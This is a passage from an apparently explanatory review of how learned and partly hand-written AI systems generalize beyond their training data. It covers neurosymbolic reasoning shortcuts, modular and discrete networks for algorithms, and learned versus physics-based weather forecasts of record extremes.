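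Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, trained four systems to add three-digit handwritten numbers, then tested them on numbers of 5, 10 and 20 digits. They gave the correct rules of addition only to DeepProbLog. Their own method, NTOC, learns logical rules during training. The other two systems are ordinary neural networks, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and a DNC (which also has an external memory). An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

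| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (given the rules) | 89.7% | 80.9% | Timed out |
| NTOC (learns rules) | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% |
| DNC | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% |

Scores can fall on longer sums even if a system adds perfectly, because it has more images to misread. Two five-digit numbers consist of 10 images, and two 20-digit numbers consist of 40. If a system misreads each image with a probability of 0.93% and adds perfectly, it gets 91%, 83% and 69% of the sums right at the three lengths, which matches NTOC's results. Liu and colleagues also found that misread images were NTOC's main source of error. At that rate, a handwritten version of the 30-digit sum in the running example would come out right only 57% of the time.

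The same calculation makes the case for written rules weaker than the table suggests. A constant error rate of 1.4% per image fits the DNC's results at all three lengths, so this ordinary network showed little sign of getting worse at addition on longer numbers. Only the LSTM clearly got worse. At its error rate for five-digit numbers, it should have got about 44% of the 20-digit sums right, but it got 35%. The DNC may have done well partly because Liu and colleagues fed all the systems one column at a time, starting from the right, which made the task much easier to extend to longer numbers, even for networks without rules.

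DeepProbLog timed out because it tries to account for every possible reading of the images. A system that picked only the most probable digit for each image could pass those digits to an ordinary adder and finish almost immediately. Marra and colleagues describe a compromise in which the software gradually narrows upper and lower bounds on the probability and stops when time runs out.

### The Tower of Hanoi with more disks

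In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Liu and colleagues used handwritten digits to represent the disks, trained the same four systems to choose the best next move with 5 disks, and tested them with 7 or 9. A policy that compares only the top disks can work for any number of disks, so the systems had to learn to ignore the rest.

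DeepProbLog, again with the correct rules, chose the best moves in 89.0% of tests, compared with 86.1% for NTOC, 79.3% for the LSTM and 66.7% for the DNC. In a second test, the number of disks stayed the same but the move sequences grew from 3 to 5. There the DNC scored 94.6%, almost the same as NTOC's 94.8%. The advantage of rules was therefore large for one kind of shift and negligible for the other, even with the same networks and game.

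### A prover that uses a language model's suggestions

In the systems above, a misread symbol usually leads to a wrong answer because, as described in the theory section, an answer is limited by every fitted part on its inference path. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2025) avoids this problem by having the networks make suggestions that the program can reject.

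Their task uses syllogistic logic, which has four kinds of statement about two groups, a and b. One kind is "all a are b", and another rules out any overlap between the groups. The remaining two mean that at least one member of a belongs to b, or that at least one does not. The system receives about 40 such statements and has to prove another from them. For example, "all ravens are birds" and "all birds are animals" prove that all ravens are animals. A hand-written prover can find every valid proof, but it may try a huge number of combinations first. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, T5 and GPT-4o-mini, to suggest which statements the proof needs. They also trained versions that suggest a contradiction to look for.

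The language models were tested under distribution shift by leaving either the five shortest or the five longest chains of "all a are b" statements out of the training data for each type of syllogism. Without the short chains, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at choosing statements for short proofs fell from 98% to 76%, and T5's fell from 99% to 84%. For one type of syllogism, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 91% to 20%. Leaving out the long chains made almost no difference, although both models did worse on long proofs whether or not the training data included long chains. Shorter inputs can therefore be harder to generalize to than longer ones.

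These mistakes don't make the hybrid's proofs wrong. The prover first searches the suggested statements, and if it finds no proof, it searches all 40. The language models also sometimes invented statements that were not on the list, so the guarantee depends on passing only listed statements to the prover, which software can easily check.

The networks affect only how long the search takes, so the hybrid lost some speed under distribution shift but no correctness. The prover needed about 500,000 steps on average when it worked alone and about 250 with suggestions from the fully trained models. With suggestions from models trained without short chains, it needed about 500 steps with GPT-4o-mini and 1,300 with T5.

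The thousandfold saving is relative to a basic prover that searches in no particular order. A chain of "all a are b" statements is a path through a graph, and standard algorithms can find such paths quickly, so a better prover would gain less. The step counts also leave out the language models' running time. The safer design works only where a program can check an answer without trusting the network. A prover can do this because its input is already in logical form, but no program can check whether an image shows a 3 without some way of reading the image.

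### Right answers from wrong symbols

The main objection to training a network through a program is that correct answers don't guarantee correct symbols. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of symbols to inputs that achieves the best possible training score but differs from the true one. More training on the same task can't correct it, because there is no training error left to reduce.

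Suppose a network reads two images, one showing a bit a and the other a bit b. A fixed program then computes a XOR b, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1, and the training labels contain only that result. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still produces the right result every time, because inverting both bits leaves their XOR unchanged. Now suppose a programmer replaces XOR with AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and keeps the trained network.

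| True bits | Bits the network reads | XOR: correct / computed | AND: correct / computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The new system is wrong whenever the bits are equal. Both programs are correct and the images haven't changed, so the error comes entirely from the interface. A larger training set would not have helped, because the labels already covered all four combinations.

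Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the readings that fit the training labels. If the network processes both images together, it can map each of the four combinations of bits to either of the two combinations with the same XOR. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings, only one of which is intended. If it processes each image separately, only two readings remain, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

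In a similar experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on images of two coins, labelled only by whether the coins showed the same side or different sides. Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one, and 33 found another that fit the labels, such as one that swapped heads and tails.

Even with the program unchanged, a shortcut can cause errors on new combinations of inputs. Suppose the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Both sums would still be correct, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, but 2 + 4 would give 7. In a larger version of this task, Marconato and colleagues trained on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, with either two even or two odd digits in each pair. DeepProbLog's F1 score was 85% on the sums but 0.1% on the digits. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the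 share of true cases found.

The same problem can occur in driving. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should. But if engineers reused the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive towards pedestrians. The system's explanations would also be wrong, because it would report a red light after stopping for a person. Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. It scored 71.4% on actions but only 39.4% on concepts.

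This objection weakens one of the main arguments for a hand-written program, that people can inspect it and reuse its parts. People can read the rule, but the network's outputs may not match the concepts named in it. This matters less if the program and the mix of inputs stay fixed, since a consistent shortcut then does no harm. But reliability under shift concerns cases where the program or the inputs change.

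### How well the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to label some symbols. In the coin experiment, 10 labelled examples raised the share of runs with the intended solution from 11% to 92%, and 20 raised it to 96%. Labels helped less in driving scenes, where concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 60.5%, but its action score fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. Some of the concept labels needed for left turns were wrong, which limited the benefit.

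Processing each input separately with the same network takes much less work where it is possible. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on sums of all 100 pairs of digits. Depending on the method, between 83% and 100% of the successful runs learned a shortcut when one network processed both images together, but none did when the network processed each image separately. They found the same for the XOR of three bits. Inverting all three bits changes the answer, so the inversion from the two-bit example is no longer possible when the same network processes each bit separately.

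Reading each digit separately was not enough when training covered only 16 pairs. The researchers then tried several additions to DeepProbLog's training, including a penalty for using some digits much more often than others and a requirement that a second network be able to redraw the image from the symbols.

| Added to training | Score on sums | Score on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1% | 0.1% |
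| Redrawing the image | 79.8% | 0.1% |
| Penalty for uneven use of digits | 98.1% | 0.1% |
| Labels for some digits | 84.9% | 0.1% |
| Labels and penalty | 91.9% | 88.0% |
| All three | 95.4% | 96.2% |

With the penalty alone, the sums were almost perfect but nearly every digit was wrong, so a developer who checked only the sums would have chosen one of the worst readings of the digits. The combination of all three worked well for DeepProbLog, but with the Semantic Loss the digit score was only 47.2%.

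A penalty of this kind can still prevent the simplest failures. In one experiment by Manhaeve and colleagues, the input was three images of digits, and the only training information was that the first two digits add up to the third. The network quickly learned to read every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. A weak penalty didn't prevent this, a medium one did in some runs, and a strong one did in every run.

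Another remedy is to train the network on several programs at once. In the bit example, labels for both XOR and AND would rule out the inverted reading. On a small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog's digit score was 0% after training on sums, 37.6% after training on products and 99.8% after training on both. This requires no digit labels, but it does require a second task that uses the same symbols and rules out the remaining shortcuts.

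More recent proposals try to reduce the number of labels needed or change how the program and network connect. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes, or representative examples of each symbol, and reports very good results with few labels. Its theoretical argument assumes that the network's internal vectors for different symbols form separate clusters. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), Takemura and Inoue encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and find that how the logic connects to the network strongly affects how well shortcuts can be reduced. Marconato and colleagues argue in their 2025 overview that a change of architecture alone can't prevent shortcuts in general, and they list finding an effective remedy without high labelling costs as an open problem.

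### Symbols that fit a faulty program

Reasoning shortcuts can occur even when the program is perfect. If the program or the labels contain mistakes, training can even reward the network for misreading the input. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "symbol hallucination" in both cases for symbols that do not appear to be in the input but lead to the right answer.

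One of their tasks is to name a plant from a photograph of a leaf. The program is a decision tree that uses the leaf's edge, shape and texture. In one example, the network that Scallop trained classified an edge as finely toothed, which led to the right plant, although it is hard to tell from the photograph whether the edge is finely toothed. When the researchers asked people to judge such cases, the judges considered the network's description of the edge wrong in 59% of cases and its description of the shape wrong in 60%. They agreed so little about texture that the photographs probably don't show it clearly enough.

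In another task, the system reads a short story and works out how two people are related. For one story, Scallop's network output a fact that the story didn't state, that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program then reached the right answer. The program couldn't have derived that answer from the stated facts alone because its rules were incomplete.

Stein and colleagues compared trained networks with foundation models, large pretrained models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. They prompted a foundation model to extract the symbols, then passed the symbols to the program. The table shows how much more accurate the best trained system was than the best prompted one.

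| Task | Advantage of the trained system |
|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | +11 points |
| Handwritten arithmetic formula | +25 points |
| Family relationships in a story | −39 points |
| Plant from a leaf | +31 points |
| Questions about a picture of objects | −15 points |

Some of the advantage of training came from wrong symbols that still led to right answers. Among the questions that Scallop got right and the prompted model got wrong, Scallop's symbols were correct in 16% of cases for leaves, 14% for pictures and none for family relationships. Because the prompted model failed on all of these questions, they probably include many unclear images and gaps in the program. The figures don't show how often Scallop's symbols were wrong overall.

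The trained systems were also more sensitive than the prompted ones to a small change in the images. After the researchers added 3% random noise, accuracy on handwritten formulas fell by 21 percentage points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one. On leaves, it fell by 11 and 6 points. In one unaltered example, Scallop's network read an ambiguous digit as a 2, which matched the label, though the digit looked more like a 1. Stein and colleagues suspect that the network had memorized the image.

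Nobody trains a prompted model on the program's answers, so it doesn't learn to invent symbols that suit the program. This removes the cause of the shortcuts described above, but the model may still use a word differently from how the programmer intended. Marra and colleagues give the same warning about using pretrained models to supply concept labels. The foundation models in the comparison are now old, and larger ones generally did better, so current models would probably narrow the gap on handwriting. Better perception would help less with leaves, because the photograph may not show the features the program needs.

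### Inputs the program cannot handle

A logical program can't derive an answer from correct symbols if no rule applies to them. In the family task, the prompted model sometimes extracted the right facts, but the system still didn't produce a correct answer because the program's rules couldn't connect them. Training hid this gap because the network learned to output false facts that the rules could use, so the system appeared to handle stories for which it had no valid rule. Measuring the rules' coverage therefore requires running the program on correct symbols, not just counting how often the system answers correctly.

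Programs that interpret language have similarly narrow limits. Manhaeve and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog to solve school word problems, such as how many books Robert has after several changes. Networks read the text and chose the order of the numbers and the operations, and the program did the arithmetic. The system solved up to 96.5% of the problems. But every problem had exactly three numbers, which the system received separately from the text, and needed two operations. The program cannot express a problem with four numbers, however accurately the networks read it.

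The syllogistic prover can derive every valid conclusion in its logic, because it searches the full list of statements when the suggestions fail. But it can only handle sentences that fit one of the logic's four kinds of statement. "Most ravens are black" fits none of them, so someone would have to extend the logic or send the sentence to a system that can handle it but lacks the prover's guarantee.

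## Networks with a fixed structure and learned parts

In the systems of the previous section, people wrote a complete logical program and a network supplied its symbols. Researchers have also tried specifying only how the parts of a network connect, or which states it may be in, and letting training determine what the parts compute. This takes less knowledge of the task than writing a program, but people can still choose the wrong structure.

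### Modules that people connect

A neural module network consists of several small networks called modules. To answer "Is there an A left of a B?" about an image, one module could find the A, another could find the B, and a third could compare their positions. People choose the layout, meaning which module feeds into which, and the word that each module receives, but they don't program what the modules do.

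Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested whether such networks can handle new combinations of familiar objects. Each image showed five characters from a set of 36 letters and digits. Each question asked whether one of these characters was left of, right of, above or below another. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character. The million training examples therefore covered 144 of the 5,040 possible questions, and the test used the other 4,896.

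The researchers compared three layouts, each with three modules:

- In the tree, one module receives the image and the first character's name, and another receives the image and the second character's name. The third module receives both outputs and the relation, such as "left of".
- In the chain, each module passes its output to the next, and only the first receives the image.
- The chain with shortcuts is the same, except that every module also receives the image.

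The tree was almost perfect on the hardest version. The chain did barely better than chance, even when each character appeared with 18 others in training. The chain with shortcuts did about as well as the better general-purpose networks, two of which, MAC and FiLM, got 14% and 35% of the hardest questions wrong.

The chain learned the task easily when training included every question, so it could represent the right answers. A likely reason for its failure is that in the hardest version the first character always determines the second, so a module that receives information about both can learn to recognize the pair instead of each character. In the tree, neither of the first two modules receives the other's word.

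*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) points out that the tree can't be compared directly with general-purpose networks, because it is given the ideal layout. One layout suits every question in this test, but ordinary questions vary in structure. Bahdanau and colleagues note that two earlier systems needed several thousand correct layouts as training examples to learn to choose their own.

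### Learning the layout

Bahdanau and colleagues also had the network learn whether to use the tree or the chain. The outcome depended heavily on the tree's initial probability. The table shows error rates on the hardest version for two types of module.

| Starting probability of the tree | Residual modules | Find modules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

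Even 10% is a generous start, because a harder task could have a huge number of possible layouts instead of two.

In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree but had the network learn which words each module should use. On the hardest version, the average error rate was 27%. When each character appeared with two others in training, nine of ten runs were almost perfect and one had an error rate of 26%. With 18 others, all ten runs succeeded. Slightly more varied data can therefore make up for some missing structure, but the network often failed to learn that structure when the data were narrowest and the structure mattered most.

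### Errors that build up over many steps

The module networks always took three steps. Many algorithms need more steps for larger inputs, which gives a network more chances to make a mistake. In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train networks to imitate textbook algorithms, usually on small graphs, and test them on larger ones. A graph is a set of connected nodes, such as towns joined by roads. Breadth-first search, for example, starts at one town and spreads outwards, so after three steps it has reached every town within three roads of the start.

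The networks typically store a vector for each node and update it at every step using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Researchers can also train them on hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate states, such as the set of towns reached so far.

Good results on small graphs do not reliably predict results on larger ones. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) found that, on one task, every type of network they tried was perfect on graphs like those in training, but accuracy on the test graphs ranged from 69% to 88%. Hints did not solve the problem, and in one comparison across 30 algorithms they lowered the average test score of all three types of network, in one case from 60% to 51%.

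A network can match every hint in training and still fail on new graphs. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained 23 copies of a network on breadth-first search. Six matched every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on large graphs that were both deep and densely connected. One of the six made no mistakes until step 16, but by step 17 it had marked every node as reached, long before the search should have reached them all.

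The failures came from the vectors that the network carried from step to step. The nodes in these graphs had unusually many neighbours, and the input from those neighbours gradually pushed the vectors away from their normal values. Training didn't penalize this drift, because 99% of the training graphs were at most five steps deep. Resetting the vectors every four steps repaired five of the six networks. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data also removed the failures, but this fix requires an engineer to know which kind of graph is missing.

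### A fixed list of states

As in Loom, rounding after every step can stop small errors from building up. Suppose a network stores 0 for "not reached" and 1 for "reached", and each step adds an error of 0.02. Without rounding, a 0 becomes 0.5 after 25 steps and no longer stands for either state. Rounding after each step keeps it at 0 unless the error in a single step exceeds 0.5.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built a network with three such restrictions:

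- After every step, each node and connection must be in one of a fixed list of states.
- Each attention head passes each node a message from one neighbour instead of a weighted average, which would spread over more neighbours as the graph grows.
- Numbers such as road lengths stay separate from the states. The network can use them to choose a neighbour, for example the one with the shortest road, and can keep them, add them or increase them by one.

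They trained it on graphs of up to 16 nodes. The table compares its share of correct nodes on graphs of 1,600 nodes with those of two ordinary graph networks, GIN and PGN.

| Task | GIN | PGN | Discrete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 86.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 17.8% | 23.1% | 100% |
| Shortest paths | 36.9% | 84.5% | 100% |
| Cheapest network linking all nodes | 43.2% | 66.8% | 100% |

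The ordinary networks got 0.0% of these graphs entirely right, even in breadth-first search, where PGN got only 1.5% of nodes wrong. Without the fixed list of states, the new design did no better than the ordinary networks.

The short list of states also allows a proof of correctness. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the messages it receives, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova were able to check every combination and confirm that the trained networks follow the original algorithms on graphs of any size. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes a similar procedure, which trains a network inside a discrete frame, extracts a discrete model by a fixed rule and verifies that the model exactly matches the intended algorithm.

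### How much help training needs

A fixed list of states stops drift, but it doesn't ensure that training finds the right rule. The discrete network needed hints at every step. During training, it also received the algorithm's true state before each step, and in the tests the true algorithm determined the number of steps. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried breadth-first search without hints, no network was perfect even on the validation graphs. The best ones used their states to record each node's distance from the start, so a network with k states failed at distances greater than k.

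*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) adapted the design to insertion sort, which moves each number left until it meets one that is no larger. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. It failed even on lists of 16 when trained without extra targets for the state of the algorithm's inner loop.

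They also examined an ordinary network trained with hints. On half of 64 test lists, its internal vectors contained the sorted order after four steps, although insertion sort needed at least 14. The network had learned a shortcut to the answer and made little use of the hints.

Anyone who can supply all these intermediate states already has the algorithm. The same is true of ALTA's training experiments. Mylonas and Spyropoulos accept this and use sorting only as a test case. The approach would be more useful if training needed only final answers.

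In November 2026, Mohsenvand's *Attention at Absolute Zero* reported a network that achieves this on some tasks. An ordinary attention head spreads its weight over many candidates, whereas "cold attention" keeps only the best candidates and counts them. The network compares these counts and passes on only yes-or-no results. At every step it rebuilds its state from the original input and these results, so it carries no continuous vector that could drift.

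One task was to find the item with the highest priority in a set. After training on sets of at most 16 items, the network was right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items in all ten runs. The accuracy of a version trained with a soft count fell to 42% on sets of 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand kept that version's trained weights but replaced the soft count with an exact one, it was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size. The network had learned the right comparisons, and the soft count caused the errors on large sets.

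On a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms, the fully discrete network was right on every test input for 9 of the 12 tasks that need only comparisons between numbers. The other 18 tasks needed a version that keeps some continuous values. The design's computation at each step grows with the cube of the number of items. It also can't express some rules, such as one for determining whether a system of equations about odd and even numbers has a solution.

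### Four mechanisms in a looped transformer

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, combined discrete states with a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. The model had to calculate variables from a list of formulas, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. For example, if x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2 and x₉₁ = 8, then x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ = 22, and x₂₃ × x₉₁ = 176, which leaves a remainder of 15. An answer counted as correct only if every variable was right. The model was trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128.

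The design has four mechanisms:

- The number of passes through the layers grows with the number of steps that the problem needs.
- Training checks intermediate results. After the third pass, for instance, the network should have calculated every variable that takes at most three steps.
- After each pass, the network converts each token's vector into symbols from fixed lists, such as a variable name and a value from 0 to 22, and then back into a vector.
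- During training, the researchers occasionally corrupt stored values, so the network learns to correct mistakes.

Altabaa and colleagues compared versions with different combinations of these mechanisms.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, trained on final answers | Failed on all but small graphs, even within the training range |
| Fixed number of passes, trained on final answers | Slightly better |
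| Transformer that writes out its reasoning | Nearly perfect up to 32 variables, but got much worse beyond about 40 |
| First two mechanisms | Better, but accuracy fell slowly as problems grew |
| First three mechanisms | Much better on large problems |
| All four | Nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

The researchers attribute the slow decline without fixed symbols to noise that builds up in the vectors. Error correction needed more layers in each pass, probably because the network has to find and repair an earlier mistake before it takes the next step. The comparison doesn't show what each mechanism contributes alone. For example, no version used fixed symbols without checks on intermediate results.

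The network still had to learn the arithmetic during training. It learned to add using waves, like the modular addition network described earlier. The 23 possible values form only 529 ordered pairs, so larger problems need more steps but hardly any new arithmetic.

### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted a transformer so that software can convert the trained network into equivalent Python code. By contrast, the programs that researchers recovered from ordinary networks often matched the original only roughly.

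As in Tracr, each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. Each attention head compares two variables using a table of matching values, then copies or counts what it finds. Feed-forward layers are lookup tables. Training selects the variables and fills in the tables. Because the choice between variables is discrete, the network starts with a mixture of all the options, which training gradually sharpens until one remains.

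The programs scored over 99% on five of seven tasks, including sorting and reversing a list, with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for tasks with brackets. They scored only 76% on listing symbols in order of frequency. They did better than an ordinary transformer at finding names of people, places and organizations in news reports.

Ordinary transformers did better on most of the seven tasks, and the gap grew with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, exceeding 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method, because for many of these tasks they could write a perfect program by hand within the same restrictions.

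Code can be readable without containing a general rule. A sorting program of about 300 lines relied partly on rules of thumb. For example, if the list contained a 1, one head made a 1 more likely in the first two places of the answer. Another program implemented "look at the previous token" as a table with an entry for each position, so it had no rule for positions beyond the table.

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found that the usual scores miss many failures. When adding numbers of only one or two digits, the best initial program got 75% of the output tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. Changing the examples, network size and length of training raised the share of correct complete answers to 76%. Converting soft choices to definite ones also reduced accuracy. Partway through training, one addition network solved 90.5%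 of sums, but the program extracted from it at that point solved only 14.2%.

Readable code helped explain one fault. A program meant to report how often each symbol occurs in a list passed every sampled test, but returned 6 when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but couldn't output a 7, because no training answer had contained one. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, all five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs.

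Such complete checks are feasible only for short inputs. For a related task, a logical solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of seven tokens and had not finished checking eight-token inputs after eight hours. The programs for ranking symbols by frequency had over 2,000 lines, and the researchers could explain individual errors but not the whole algorithm.

### When the structure doesn't suit the task

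In an ordinary transformer, a token's content and position both affect which other tokens it attends to. *Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) tested a transformer in which attention depends only on position. Training still determines the attention pattern, which is then the same for every input.

A fixed structure suits calculations that always combine the same positions. To find the smallest of eight numbers, for example, a program can compare them in four pairs, keep the smaller number from each pair, and repeat until one number is left. The first round compares the same pairs of positions whatever the numbers are, and later rounds can too if the program stores each result in a fixed position.

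In ordinary attention, larger numbers can change the weights. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 2, they get about 27% and 73% of the weight. If their scores rise to 10 and 20, the second token gets almost all of it.

Back de Luca and colleagues trained both kinds of transformer on lists of numbers between −2 and 2, then tested them on wider ranges. The five tasks were sorting and calculating running totals, minimums, medians and largest sums of neighbouring numbers. The version with positional attention was much more stable as the range grew.

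Transformers with positional attention did poorly at continuing repeated patterns such as A B C A B, where a network has to look up the earlier B, whose position varies between inputs. The test required up to three such lookups in a row, each starting from the result of the previous one. On familiar inputs, ordinary transformers with three layers made almost no errors, while those with positional attention generally did worse and needed more layers.

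Positional attention again did poorly on sequences of letters that were absent from training, but Back de Luca and colleagues report that ordinary transformers did too. The disadvantage of the unsuitable structure is therefore clearest on inputs similar to the training data.

The researchers proved that, despite the restriction, positional attention can perform this task and a broad class of other parallel computations if the network has enough layers. They suspect that a solution is hard to learn when the required connections change with every input.

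It can also be hard to tell in advance which structure suits a task. In another test, the network received a list of labelled numbers and had to find, for example, the smallest among four named categories. Positional attention did better than ordinary attention on new categories and larger numbers, even though the task requires matching names, which seems to favour ordinary attention. Back de Luca and colleagues explain this result by pointing out that no match depends on the result of an earlier one. All their tests used inputs of a fixed length, so they don't show whether positional attention would help a network trained on ten-digit sums to add 30-digit numbers.

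## Weather models, chess engines and self-driving cars

The experiments above mostly used small, artificial tasks. In weather forecasting, chess and driving, engineers have swapped hand-written and learned parts in systems that people use every day. These cases show how such swaps perform at full scale, but developers often changed several things at once, so the effect of the swap alone is hard to measure.

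### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and stores the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in each one. It uses the equations of motion to calculate how these values change over a short time step, and repeats this until it reaches the time of the forecast. The model is only partly exact, because clouds and other processes smaller than a cell need approximate formulas, called parameterizations.

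The equations also apply to storms stronger than any on record. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a tropical cyclone roughly satisfy

G = V²/r + f × V,

where V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, f depends on the latitude, and G measures how steeply the pressure falls towards the centre. At 50 kilometres from the centre and 20 degrees latitude, f is about 0.00005 per second, so a wind of 50 metres per second goes with G = 0.0525. If G doubles, the wind has to rise to about 71 metres per second. Nobody needs an example of such a storm to work this out.

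A learned weather forecaster does not contain the equations of atmospheric physics. A network reads the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. These networks replace the forecasting step, but they still depend on the equations for their data. Most learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and most start their forecasts from a state that a physics-based system has estimated from the latest observations.

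Learned models now forecast weather better, on average, than physics-based models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed studies and cites two early results. GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. HRES is the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GenCast, a learned model that produces many possible forecasts instead of one, beat ECMWF's equivalent system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

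Once trained, learned models are also 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than leading physics-based models, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A forecasting centre can use this speed to produce many more forecasts and estimate how likely each outcome is.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on rare events such as weather records, which are out-of-distribution by definition. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; preprint August 2025) compares HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. It counts a value as a record if it exceeded everything in the 1979–2017 data for the same grid cell and month. In 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records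 and 53,345 wind records over land. Many of these belong to the same events, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

Across all the forecasts for 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The results for 2018 were similar.

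The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions were capped near the highest value in the training data. This looks more like the drift towards a constant described in the theory section than a straight-line extrapolation. The three models also tended to miss the same records, so combining them might not help much. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* reports that Fischer called the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

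#### An objection to the comparison

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison was unfair. GraphCast was trained to minimize squared error, and the best prediction by that measure is the average of all plausible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and Fuxi were trained to minimize absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median, another middle value. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees and the record is 41, the best single prediction by squared error is 40. A model trained that way would never forecast a record in this case, even if it had learned that a record had a 50% chance. HRES simulates one possible future, so it would forecast 42 about half the time.

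This helps explain why the learned models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. If a single simulation is equally likely to give 38 or 42 degrees, the average forecast is 40. When the temperature turns out to be 42, the average is off by 2 degrees, while the single simulation is off by 0 or 4, a root-mean-square error of 2.8. Averaging should therefore reduce the error even on records, so HRES must have had some other advantage, perhaps its finer grid. In the data of Wessel and colleagues, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the average of ECMWF's ensemble on more than 80% of records, whereas a typical ensemble member would do so about half the time.

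To avoid the problem, they compared ensembles, sets of about 50 forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen (a version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They also included ECMWF's ensemble with a simple statistical correction fitted to its past errors. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't.

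| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Baseline | 39–45% |
| ECMWF with correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

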